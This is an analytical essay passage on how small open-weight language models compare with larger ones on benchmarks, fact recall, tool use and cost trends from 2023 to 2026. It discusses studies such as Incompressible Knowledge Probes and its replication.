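Many newer small models let the user turn reasoning off, which gives a comparison with identical parameters. Here are the results for Qwen3.5 35B A3B, as listed in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* and Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)*, with misplaced decimal points corrected:

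| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.9% | 84.5% | 2.6 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 12.8% | 19.7% | 6.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (work in a computer terminal) | 10.6% | 26.5% | 15.9 points |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 44.5% | 72.5% | 28.0 points |

On GPQA Diamond, the model does almost as well with reasoning off, and it scores 31 points higher than Mistral Small 3.2 did eight months earlier. Most of that gain therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning mode. Better training must account for much of it, but a model that has learned to reason may still write longer answers with reasoning off, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so the gain can't count entirely as a research gain.

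The number of tokens varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives these totals for the whole Intelligence Index:

| Model | Score and output tokens, reasoning off | Score and output tokens, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 37, with 25 million | 42, with 98 million |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32, with 7.1 million | 39, with 39 million |

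Qwen3.5 27B scored 5 points higher with reasoning on than with it off, but used four times as many tokens. With reasoning off, it matched Qwen3.5 35B A3B with reasoning on, using a quarter as many tokens. But Qwen3.5 35B A3B is a mixture of experts with only 3 billion active parameters, so generating its 100 million tokens took less than half as much computation as the 27B model used.

Smaller models can match a larger model's score by generating far more tokens. In March 2026 Alibaba released a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that scored 32 with reasoning on, the same as Gemma 4 31B with reasoning off. It used more than 200 million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). It therefore did at least eight times as much computation as Gemma, despite being smaller.

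### The best models for one card in 2026

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis named OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B the most intelligent model for a consumer graphics card (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's table lists two slightly larger models that score higher and would fit on an RTX 5090. On the version of Artificial Analysis's index in use in April 2026, gpt-oss-20B scored about 24 at high effort and Qwen3.5 27B scored 42. Gemma 3, from March 2025, had scored 10.

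Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 points, matching OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the Qwen model in early 2026, so the lag was about half a year, similar to Epoch AI's earlier estimate. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.5 27B scored 86%, and Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 85%. However, the Qwen model was far behind GPT-5 on factual recall.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026. At its highest effort setting, it scored 52 on a later version of the index (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), matching OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort. Two much larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion, scored only one point higher.

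The DeepSeek version in that comparison dates from the same month, so neither company had extra time to improve its methods. The two models scored almost the same despite a 63-fold difference in size. Both large models are mixtures of experts, and the index combines tests that depend on size to different degrees. The comparison is a reason not to treat a size ratio such as GPT-4's to Phi 3 Medium's as a measure of progress over time.

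Much of Qwen3.8's score depends on reasoning effort. The vendor Qubrid cites Artificial Analysis results of 35 with reasoning off and 44 at medium effort, which used nearly three times as many tokens. Even with reasoning off, Qwen3.8 came within 3 points of the previous model of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 38 with reasoning on.

Artificial Analysis has since changed to a harder index, made up largely of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives these results:

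| Effort setting | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 10 | 13.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Highest | 20 | 28.8 |

The score fell from 52 to 20 because the tests were harder. Other models' scores also fall on harder questions, so the drop is not evidence about the lag. At the highest setting, the model generated about 64 tokens per second, or about 110,000 tokens in the 28.8 minutes it took per task. Reasoning doubled the score and roughly doubled the time.

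On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters. ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports Alibaba's claims that the model beats Qwen3.8-27B on most benchmarks and that a quantized version runs on a single card. If independent tests confirm these claims, the new model achieves its scores with about a ninth of Qwen3.8's computation per token, though it needs somewhat more memory.

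### Long tasks and unfamiliar tests

The small models of early 2026 were no further behind on published agentic benchmarks than on other benchmarks. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of Terminal-Bench Hard, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort.

These scores depend heavily on what a developer trains for. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 86.0% on GPQA Diamond and Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3%. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, Qwen scored 73.4% and Gemma 52.0%, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*. A small model can therefore match a leading model on science questions and still be far behind another small model on software work.

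*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) explains how open-weight developers keep up on such benchmarks. Leading American laboratories pay large sums for new training environments, simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Developers that follow them, many in China, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. A company can also build an environment that resembles a particular benchmark. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more in fields such as law and accounting, where training data is less public than computer code.

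He considers the open-weight models strong, but notes that they are far behind on a few unusual tests, including WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. They also handle long contexts less well, so users have to restart long tasks with a fresh context more often. His comments concern open-weight models in general, most of which are too large for a gaming card. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months, but six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag for models that fit on one card is probably also longer on unfamiliar work than on well-known benchmarks, but these figures don't show by how much.

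Long tasks are also slow to run on the card. In the agentic tests of Qwen3.8 27B, the model processed about 77 input tokens for every token it generated, because each step uses the context from earlier steps and adds to it. Tom's Hardware ran the model on an RTX 5090 with llama.cpp, a common program for home use. The card had enough memory for the full context of 262,000 tokens, but at long contexts the first token took about 30 minutes to appear. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to the software, so better programs may remove much of it.

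## Rare facts: a test of what small models can store

Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort on a broad index of tests but was far behind at recalling facts. That could happen if better training fits more skill into each parameter but not more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the AI assistant company Pine AI, tests this idea with questions about obscure facts. Li published it in April 2026 and revised it in July, after two other researchers found errors.

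### Why facts take up space

A model that has learned to multiply can multiply numbers it has never seen, so one short procedure covers any number of cases. But it can't work out the year a particular bridge opened from anything else it knows, so it has to store the year itself. Better training may let a model represent a skill in fewer bits, but an arbitrary fact always takes up some minimum number of bits.

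Storing a founding year takes at least about 9 bits if the year lies between 1500 and 2025, since there are roughly 500 possibilities and $\log_2 500 \approx 9$.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites two estimates of how much a parameter can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and arrived at about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6 bits, but they measured how much of its training data a model memorises, as distinct from the general patterns it learns. The first estimate is closer to the question here. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it gives an upper bound of

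$$4 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 1 \text{ gigabyte}$$

That is enough for about 890 million founding years. A real model must store far fewer, because the estimate assumes ideal training and the model also needs parameters for language and reasoning. For comparison, a 2024 study cited in the same paper estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

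Compression also limits how much a model can store. A 4-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 2 gigabytes, and no training method could make it hold more information than that.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test has 1,400 questions. He took 557 from Wikidata, had GPT-5 write 401, based 345 on records of computer scientists, and added 97 by hand or from earlier versions. He left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

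A question's tier of obscurity depends on which of six increasingly capable models answer it correctly. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen2.5 7B doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. One first-tier question is about the capital of Norway, a fifth-tier question is about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a seventh-tier question is about the country where Tadekho Hill lies (Canada).

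Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers. In the revised version, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. When asked about a computer scientist, the tested model earns the full point for naming the person's field and something specific, such as a paper or a co-author, and half a point for the field alone. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

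| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 98% | 79% | 26% | 7% | 6% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 98% | 98% | 64% | 36% | 15% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 billion | 99% | 98% | 86% | 72% | 32% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% | 64% | 69% |

All four models correctly answer questions about the most common facts. The smallest falls behind from the second tier on and answers almost no questions correctly in the fourth, where DeepSeek-V3 still answers 89% correctly.

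Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$\text{score} = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size raises the score by about 16 percentage points, and halving the size lowers it by about 5 points. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

Individual models can still be far from the line. Llama 3 8B scored 44% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 34%, although they are almost the same size. That gap corresponds to a fourfold difference in parameters under the formula. Differences in training text or in how readily the models guess may explain it.

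### What helps with skills but not with facts

In a mixture-of-experts model, even the parameters that are inactive for a given token can store facts. Among the 41 such models in the fit, total size explains 67% of the variation in scores and active size only 41%. The difference is partly an artefact of the narrow range of active sizes, since most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. But individual scores also suggest that total size matters more than active size. Qwen3.5 35B A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, scored 55%, slightly more than the 52% of Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

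Li compared 30 models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning raised the score by only 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared in the seventh tier. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

Distillation from R1 didn't pass on R1's factual knowledge either. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student came close to R1 on reasoning tests, but on the factual test it scored 57.2%, compared with 70.3% for R1 and 56.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek built it from. Most of the training samples were mathematics and programming, so this isn't a strict test of what distillation can do.

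### No clear progress at a fixed size

To find out whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* adds the release date to the fit:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 \times \text{months}$$

If the densing law applied to these questions, a model of fixed size would gain as much in 3.5 months as it would from doubling its parameters. With $\beta_1$ at 0.149, the gain would be $0.149 \times 0.301 / 3.5$, or about 0.013 a month, which is 15 percentage points a year.

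The April version covered 96 open-weight models released between 2023 and April 2026. Its estimate of $\beta_2$ was −0.0010 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0031 to +0.0008. The revision covers 100 models, the latest from June 2026, and estimates $\beta_2$ at +0.0013 a month, with an interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both are far below what the densing law predicts.

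The revised estimate is consistent with slow progress. A gain of 0.0013 a month would reduce the model size needed for a given score by about a fifth each year, and a gain at the top of the interval would reduce it by nearly half. The densing law, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, implies an elevenfold reduction each year.

Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5% on the rare facts, and Gemma 4 31B, which is about a year newer and slightly larger, scored 47.0%. But the newer model scored more than three times as high on Artificial Analysis's general index, even with reasoning off. Alibaba's models improved somewhat on facts, from 47% for Qwen3 32B to 52% for the newer and smaller Qwen3.5 27B.

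If newer models refuse to answer more often, their scores could hide some growth in knowledge. Under the revised scoring, a refusal earns no point even when the model knows the answer. But the April version subtracted a point for a wrong answer, so refusing could improve a score. The slope was close to zero under both rules, so a large hidden trend is unlikely.

The trend may be flat because developers had little reason to teach small models rare facts, rather than because the models can't store more. Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often its training text states that fact. Across 78 Wikidata questions, the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of models that answered correctly. Even for well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, presumably because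 most texts that mention them don't give the year.

A developer could therefore probably improve a small model's knowledge of a subject by training it on more text that states the relevant facts. Once the model reached its capacity, however, new facts would have to displace others.

### A replication and a revision

The April version attracted attention mainly for using the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two problems.

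The first concerned the penalty for wrong answers. A model that guessed a lot could get a negative score in a tier. According to the paper, negative scores counted as they were, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often. Without the floor at zero, scores fell from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models below 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion.

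By raising the scores of the smallest models, the floor flattens the line, so the same difference in score implies a larger difference in size. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is estimated to be 4.8 times as large with the floor, compared with 2.3 times without it. The floor also loosens the fit, with size explaining 82% of the variation instead of 92%.

The second problem was faulty questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Among the questions about computer scientists, the share was 25%, mostly because several researchers had the same name. One Wikidata question asks which country Cape Simpson is in. The listed answer is Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Benjamin and Lawrence didn't have time to check every answer by hand, so they probably missed some faulty questions.

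Correcting both problems reduced the estimates for the leading closed models several-fold. Li's revision then changed them again:

| Model | Actual size | April version | Benjamin and Lawrence | July revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 40.8 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 7.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
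| Kimi K2.5 | 1.0 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 trillion | 0.59 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 0.64 trillion |

The Gemini estimates are inflated in every version because Li used that model to sort the questions into tiers. Benjamin and Lawrence take the size of the change as a sign that the method can't yet measure closed models reliably. They don't claim that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters.

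Li agreed. In a reply to Benjamin and Lawrence, he said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody else had reviewed them. He also listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters depending on the scoring rule and choice of models, and concluded that "no single point estimate is honest".

The flat time trend held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the test with allowances for each company and each model family, without the reasoning versions, without the open-weight models that defined the tiers, and with and without the floor. The slope stayed within 0.004 a month of zero every time, while the densing law predicted 0.0117 on the April data. The roughly logarithmic relation between score and size also held, as did the advantage of total over active parameters. The errors had distorted the estimates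 for closed models by changing how score relates to size, but they changed the trend over time little because they affected old and new models alike.

In the July revision, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative and the floor no longer matters. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions and replaced the single estimates with wide ranges. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

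The new scoring underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.5 at 892 billion, a difference Li attributes to refusals. It also gives full credit for lucky guesses. SmolLM2-360M, with only 360 million parameters, scored 18% in the most obscure tier, close to GPT-5.5's 20%, so scores in that tier are a poor measure of knowledge.

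### What this means for the densing law

The time test limits the scope of the densing law without refuting it, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes the test as a falsification. Xiao and colleagues derived the law mostly from tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and Benjamin and Lawrence point out that Xiao's group didn't intend it to cover the recall of rare facts. Li himself accepts the law for skills such as reasoning and following instructions.

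Most benchmarks test a mix of skill and recall. In Li's comparison of models at a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose quickly, but scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose by only 0.03 points a month. The SimpleQA figure comes from ten models, but it agrees with the result on Li's own questions. MMLU-Pro requires both reasoning and knowledge, which may be why the best models with 13 billion parameters reach only about 52% on it. The densing law is less useful for predicting how small a model can do a task when the task depends more on uncommon facts.

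### Knowledge that people use at work

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tests knowledge with more practical value than the founding year of a small town, using 321 questions from six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. All the exams took place in 2026, after the training cutoff of every model that reports one.

Among the nine open-weight models, those with more total parameters tended to score higher without tools (correlation 0.82). This estimate is rough because it rests on only nine models, and its standard 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.96. At least six of the nine have around half a trillion parameters or more, so the result is only indirect evidence about models small enough to run on a phone or a gaming graphics card.

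Sugiura and colleagues also had a language model classify the reason for each failure. For most models, the most common reason was missing or incorrect knowledge. Models often explained the purpose of a law correctly but couldn't list its requirements. Few failures came from calculation errors alone. One of the researchers checked 30 of these labels by hand and agreed with 26.

Some smaller models beat larger ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73%, while Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4 scored between 58% and 62% with about twice as many parameters. Kimi K3's developer trained it further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 3.5 points higher with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Size limits what a model can store, but these models evidently differ in how much relevant knowledge they hold and how well they use it.

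### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. Sugiura and colleagues tested this by giving the same models a computer terminal and web access, and instructing them not to look for the published answers. An automated check found violations in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 0.6 |
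| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 97.3% | 3.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 92.9% | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1% | 91.5% | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1% | 74.7% | 15.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 87.6% | 29.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9% | 75.8% | 24.9 |

Tools made up for much of the difference in size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but its lead shrank from 10 points without tools to 1.4 points with them. GLM 5.3 Flash with tools scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro without them.

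Looking things up accounts for only part of the gain. The four models examined in detail used the web in 56% to 66% of tasks and ran calculations in 9% to 28%. Without tools, GLM 5.3 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Flash had also failed some questions because they reached the length limit before answering, and working in several steps may have helped them avoid that. The scores with tools are also slightly inflated, because they come from whichever of two or three control programs worked best for each model.

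The exams suit this approach unusually well because the Japanese government publishes the relevant laws in an official online database, which all four models used more than any other site. Questions would be harder if their answers were scattered across many documents or appeared in none.

Even with web access, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash stayed about 20 points behind the leaders, and the ranking changed little. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge helps a model decide what to look up and how to apply what it finds. That is plausible, but the ranking alone doesn't prove it, because the models that know more may also be better at reasoning and using tools.

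A model also needs to recognise when it doesn't know something, or it has no reason to search. Small models can be very bad at this. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to correctly answer one of the more obscure questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of admitting they didn't know. For OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini, the figure was 3% to 4%. Training can evidently teach smaller models to admit ignorance, even though they can't store every fact.

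Searching the web for facts also removes some of the reasons for running a model at home, because it requires a connection and reveals the subject of the question to someone else. The model then has to process the pages it finds, which can be slow on a gaming card. A database on the device's disk would work offline, keep the question private, and not need the fast memory that parameters do, but the user would have to know in advance which facts to store.

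## How laboratories spent the gains

Even if a small model can hold certain skills, users get them only if somebody trains that model. A laboratory that learns to match last year's best model at a third of the cost can instead train a larger model with the same money, let the new model write longer answers, or keep the method secret. If every laboratory did so, no smaller model of last year's quality would appear, even though someone knew how to build one.

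Laboratories have done all of these things since 2023, but they have also kept releasing small models. Efficiency gains seem to have reached these models several months to a year late, rather than being blocked permanently.

### What a leader's spending does to followers

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced the distinction between the access effect (the same performance with fewer resources) and the performance effect (higher performance with the same resources), and applied it to training data.

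Pilz and colleagues replace data with money. The performance $p$ that a developer gets from an investment $i$ is

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ gives the number of operations the money buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance those operations produce. Cheaper chips improve $f_h$ and better methods improve $f_a$.

Suppose a leading laboratory spends $100 million to reach a new level of performance, and the cost of reaching that level then falls threefold a year. A company with $10 million can reach it after about 2.1 years, and a research group with $100,000 after about 6.3 years. The leader may meanwhile have spent a billion dollars on a far better model, which widens the gap but doesn't change when the other two reach the original level.

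Secrecy does change the dates. If followers miss some of the leader's methods and their costs fall only twofold a year, the company with $10 million needs 3.3 years. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods can still spread through leaks and employees who change companies, and other laboratories can discover them independently.

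Laboratories behind the leader can catch up completely on tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing by spending more on this task. Once models do a task about as well as anyone needs, further progress mainly makes it cheaper to do.

However, Pilz and colleagues model the cost of training, not the size of the trained model. A later developer could match an earlier model's performance for a tenth of the cost by training a mixture-of-experts model too large for any home computer's memory. Whether small models also reach that performance depends on what developers choose to build.

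### Larger flagships, with small models beside them

The largest open-weight models grew 40-fold in three years, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| Large open-weight model | Released | Parameters | Small model from the same or a similar developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | Llama 2 7B (Meta) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Llama 3 8B (Meta) |
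| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | R1's students, 1.5 to 70 billion (DeepSeek) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1.0 trillion | Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Alibaba) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.7 trillion | Gemma 4 31B (Google) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) |

Total parameter counts overstate how much the computation per token has grown. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, about half as many as Llama 2 70B. The memory these models need has grown much faster, and it is the reason they don't run on home computers.

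Developers therefore put gains into larger models, but they still built small ones. A small model adds little to the total training compute. By the usual approximation, Meta's 405-billion-parameter flagship took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and Llama 3 8B took less than 2% of that. Developers can also use the flagship to help train the small model.

The small models in the table haven't become smaller over time. Developers tend to pick a size that suits a common device and then improve quality at that size, so the performance effect also applies to small models. A small model matches an old flagship once scores at its size have risen to the flagship's level.

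Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which has about 1 trillion parameters, in September 2025. It scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. Five months later, Alibaba matched that score with Qwen3.5 35B A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about a twenty-ninth as many.

That ratio overstates the progress made in five months. The tested version of Qwen3-Max is for ordinary answers rather than long reasoning, and the confidence interval for its score runs from 140 to 159. Size also makes little difference to the index within one generation. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, released the same month as the 35-billion-parameter one, scores about one point higher.

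Companies that keep their models' parameters private also sell small versions of those models. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scores 141 on Epoch AI's index at high effort, compared with 138 for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released four months earlier. GPT-5.4 nano, released in March 2026, scores 146, about the same as the larger GPT-5 mini, released seven months earlier. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of any of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much smaller the newer ones are. Customers also can't run them on their own hardware.

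### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI built its next flagship, GPT-5, released in August, by applying more post-training to a smaller model. Post-training is all training after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for o1.

The size of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's, but marks the estimate as speculative. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a figure of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is 60 times the GPT-5 estimate. That figure comes from a website that estimates the sizes of undisclosed models. It is also eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest training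 runs in its table, so a ratio of 60 is probably too high.

Leading laboratories don't always use efficiency gains to build larger models. If further reasoning training improves a model more per dollar than extra parameters do, a laboratory has a reason to keep the model smaller. Reinforcement learning strengthens that reason, because the model must generate a huge number of attempts during training, and a smaller model generates them more cheaply.

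GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4.5, but people can't run it at home because it is available only as an online service. Its long reasoning also uses extra computation per answer, which offsets some of the saving from its smaller size.

### The same progress, spent in two ways

Mertens and colleagues, at MIT, tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from larger training runs, from methods that the whole field shares, and from methods particular to one company. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model's MMLU-Pro score $y$, corrected for guessing, they fitted

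$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, and $C$ is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the progress shared by all models from the same period, $\nu_j$ is a particular company's advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains for the individual model.

Dividing one of these terms by $\beta_c$ converts it into an amount of compute. For shared progress over the whole period, $\delta_t$ is 0.692 and $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so the compute-equivalent gain is $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or about 7.5.

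The researchers then compared the best model at the start of their data with the best at the end. They did the same for the smallest training runs by major developers that reached a score of 15%:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest run reaching 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
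| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the largest models, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. Among the small ones, training compute fell 50-fold while the score stayed about the same, because shared progress and company methods offset the reduction. Shared progress contributes 0.7 in both columns because the formula gives the same amount to every model of a period. OpenAI added it to a far larger training run, while Nvidia, which made Minitron 4B, could use it to reach about the same score with a smaller run.

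Model size fell much less than training compute. Minitron 4B is five times smaller than Google's Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters. The 50-fold fall in compute does not account for training the larger model from which Nvidia made Minitron. Nvidia cut that model down and then trained the smaller version on the larger model's outputs, so the study's compute figure for Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens. Mertens and colleagues include the benefit of such a teacher model among company methods.

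A score of 15% is also a low bar, equivalent to about 24% before the correction for guessing.

The formula applies the same factor for shared progress at every scale, so it can't show whether small training runs benefit less. Mertens and colleagues also fitted it separately to 61 models from major developers with less training compute and 61 with more. By the same conversion, shared progress is a factor of about 1.7 in the lower-compute group, statistically indistinguishable from no gain, and about 51 in the higher-compute group. This fits the earlier evidence for scale-dependent gains, but the estimates are very imprecise because each group has so few models.

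The company effects partly test whether secrecy matters. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times more efficiently than those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times more efficiently. But Microsoft publishes the parameters of its Phi models, so anyone can run them without knowing how they were trained. An advantage that large may come partly from training on exam-like questions, which the formula would count as efficiency.

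For OpenAI and Anthropic, which reveal much less, the estimated advantages are smaller than Microsoft's and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study could have missed useful secrets at these companies, because it relies mostly on guesses about their models' training compute and leaves out reasoning models, where secret methods may have mattered most. The finding that compute drove progress at the top is firmer, since it held when the researchers dropped all the models whose compute figures came from the estimates website.

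### A fixed level gets cheaper while the best gets dearer

The same price data show both the access effect and the rising cost of leadership. *The Price of Progress* estimates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any seller charged per token. A model that writes very long answers therefore counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

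Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on OTIS Mock AIME. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even as computation gets cheaper, if each new record takes much more of it. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next record needs a hundred times as much, that record costs ten times as much as the last one.

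On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among the best-value models, but by only 0.68 with cost held constant. Spending mattered less on the other two tests, where record scores rose 12% to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend.

Prices also fell faster at higher levels of quality. In the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. Someone who needed only modest, long-established quality saved comparatively little in this period.

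A lower price doesn't necessarily mean a smaller model either. Among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models offered much of the best value at moderate and high cost, while models without experts levelled off at about 60% on GPQA Diamond. Some of the saving therefore came from models that do less computation per token but need just as much memory.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures prices across the whole market rather than the lowest price for each score. The study combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score based on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. When Zhu followed each existing model, its price fell only 7% a year.

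The difference arises because sellers rarely cut the price of a model they already offer, and instead bring out a better one at a similar price. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole 40% fall comes from the models' greater capability.

Small models account for much of that fall in the index, which dropped in a few steps as new models entered the data. Zhu attributes 43% of the September 2025 drop to GPT-5 nano and 21% to GPT-5 mini, and 66% of the May drop to GPT-4.1 nano. An existing level of capability became cheaper largely when OpenAI released small versions of its new models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the argument about blocked transfer were right.

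A fall of 40% a year is still far less than the fivefold to tenfold fall that *The Price of Progress* found. The two studies cover different periods, and Zhu's main index includes every model on sale, not just the best-value ones. But even the lowest price for a model above a fixed capability level fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. Zhu's index also stopped falling between January and July 2026.

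The result also depends on the benchmarks. Six of the ten that anchor Zhu's capability score show signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Without those six, the annual fall shrinks to 29%, and the interval includes zero.

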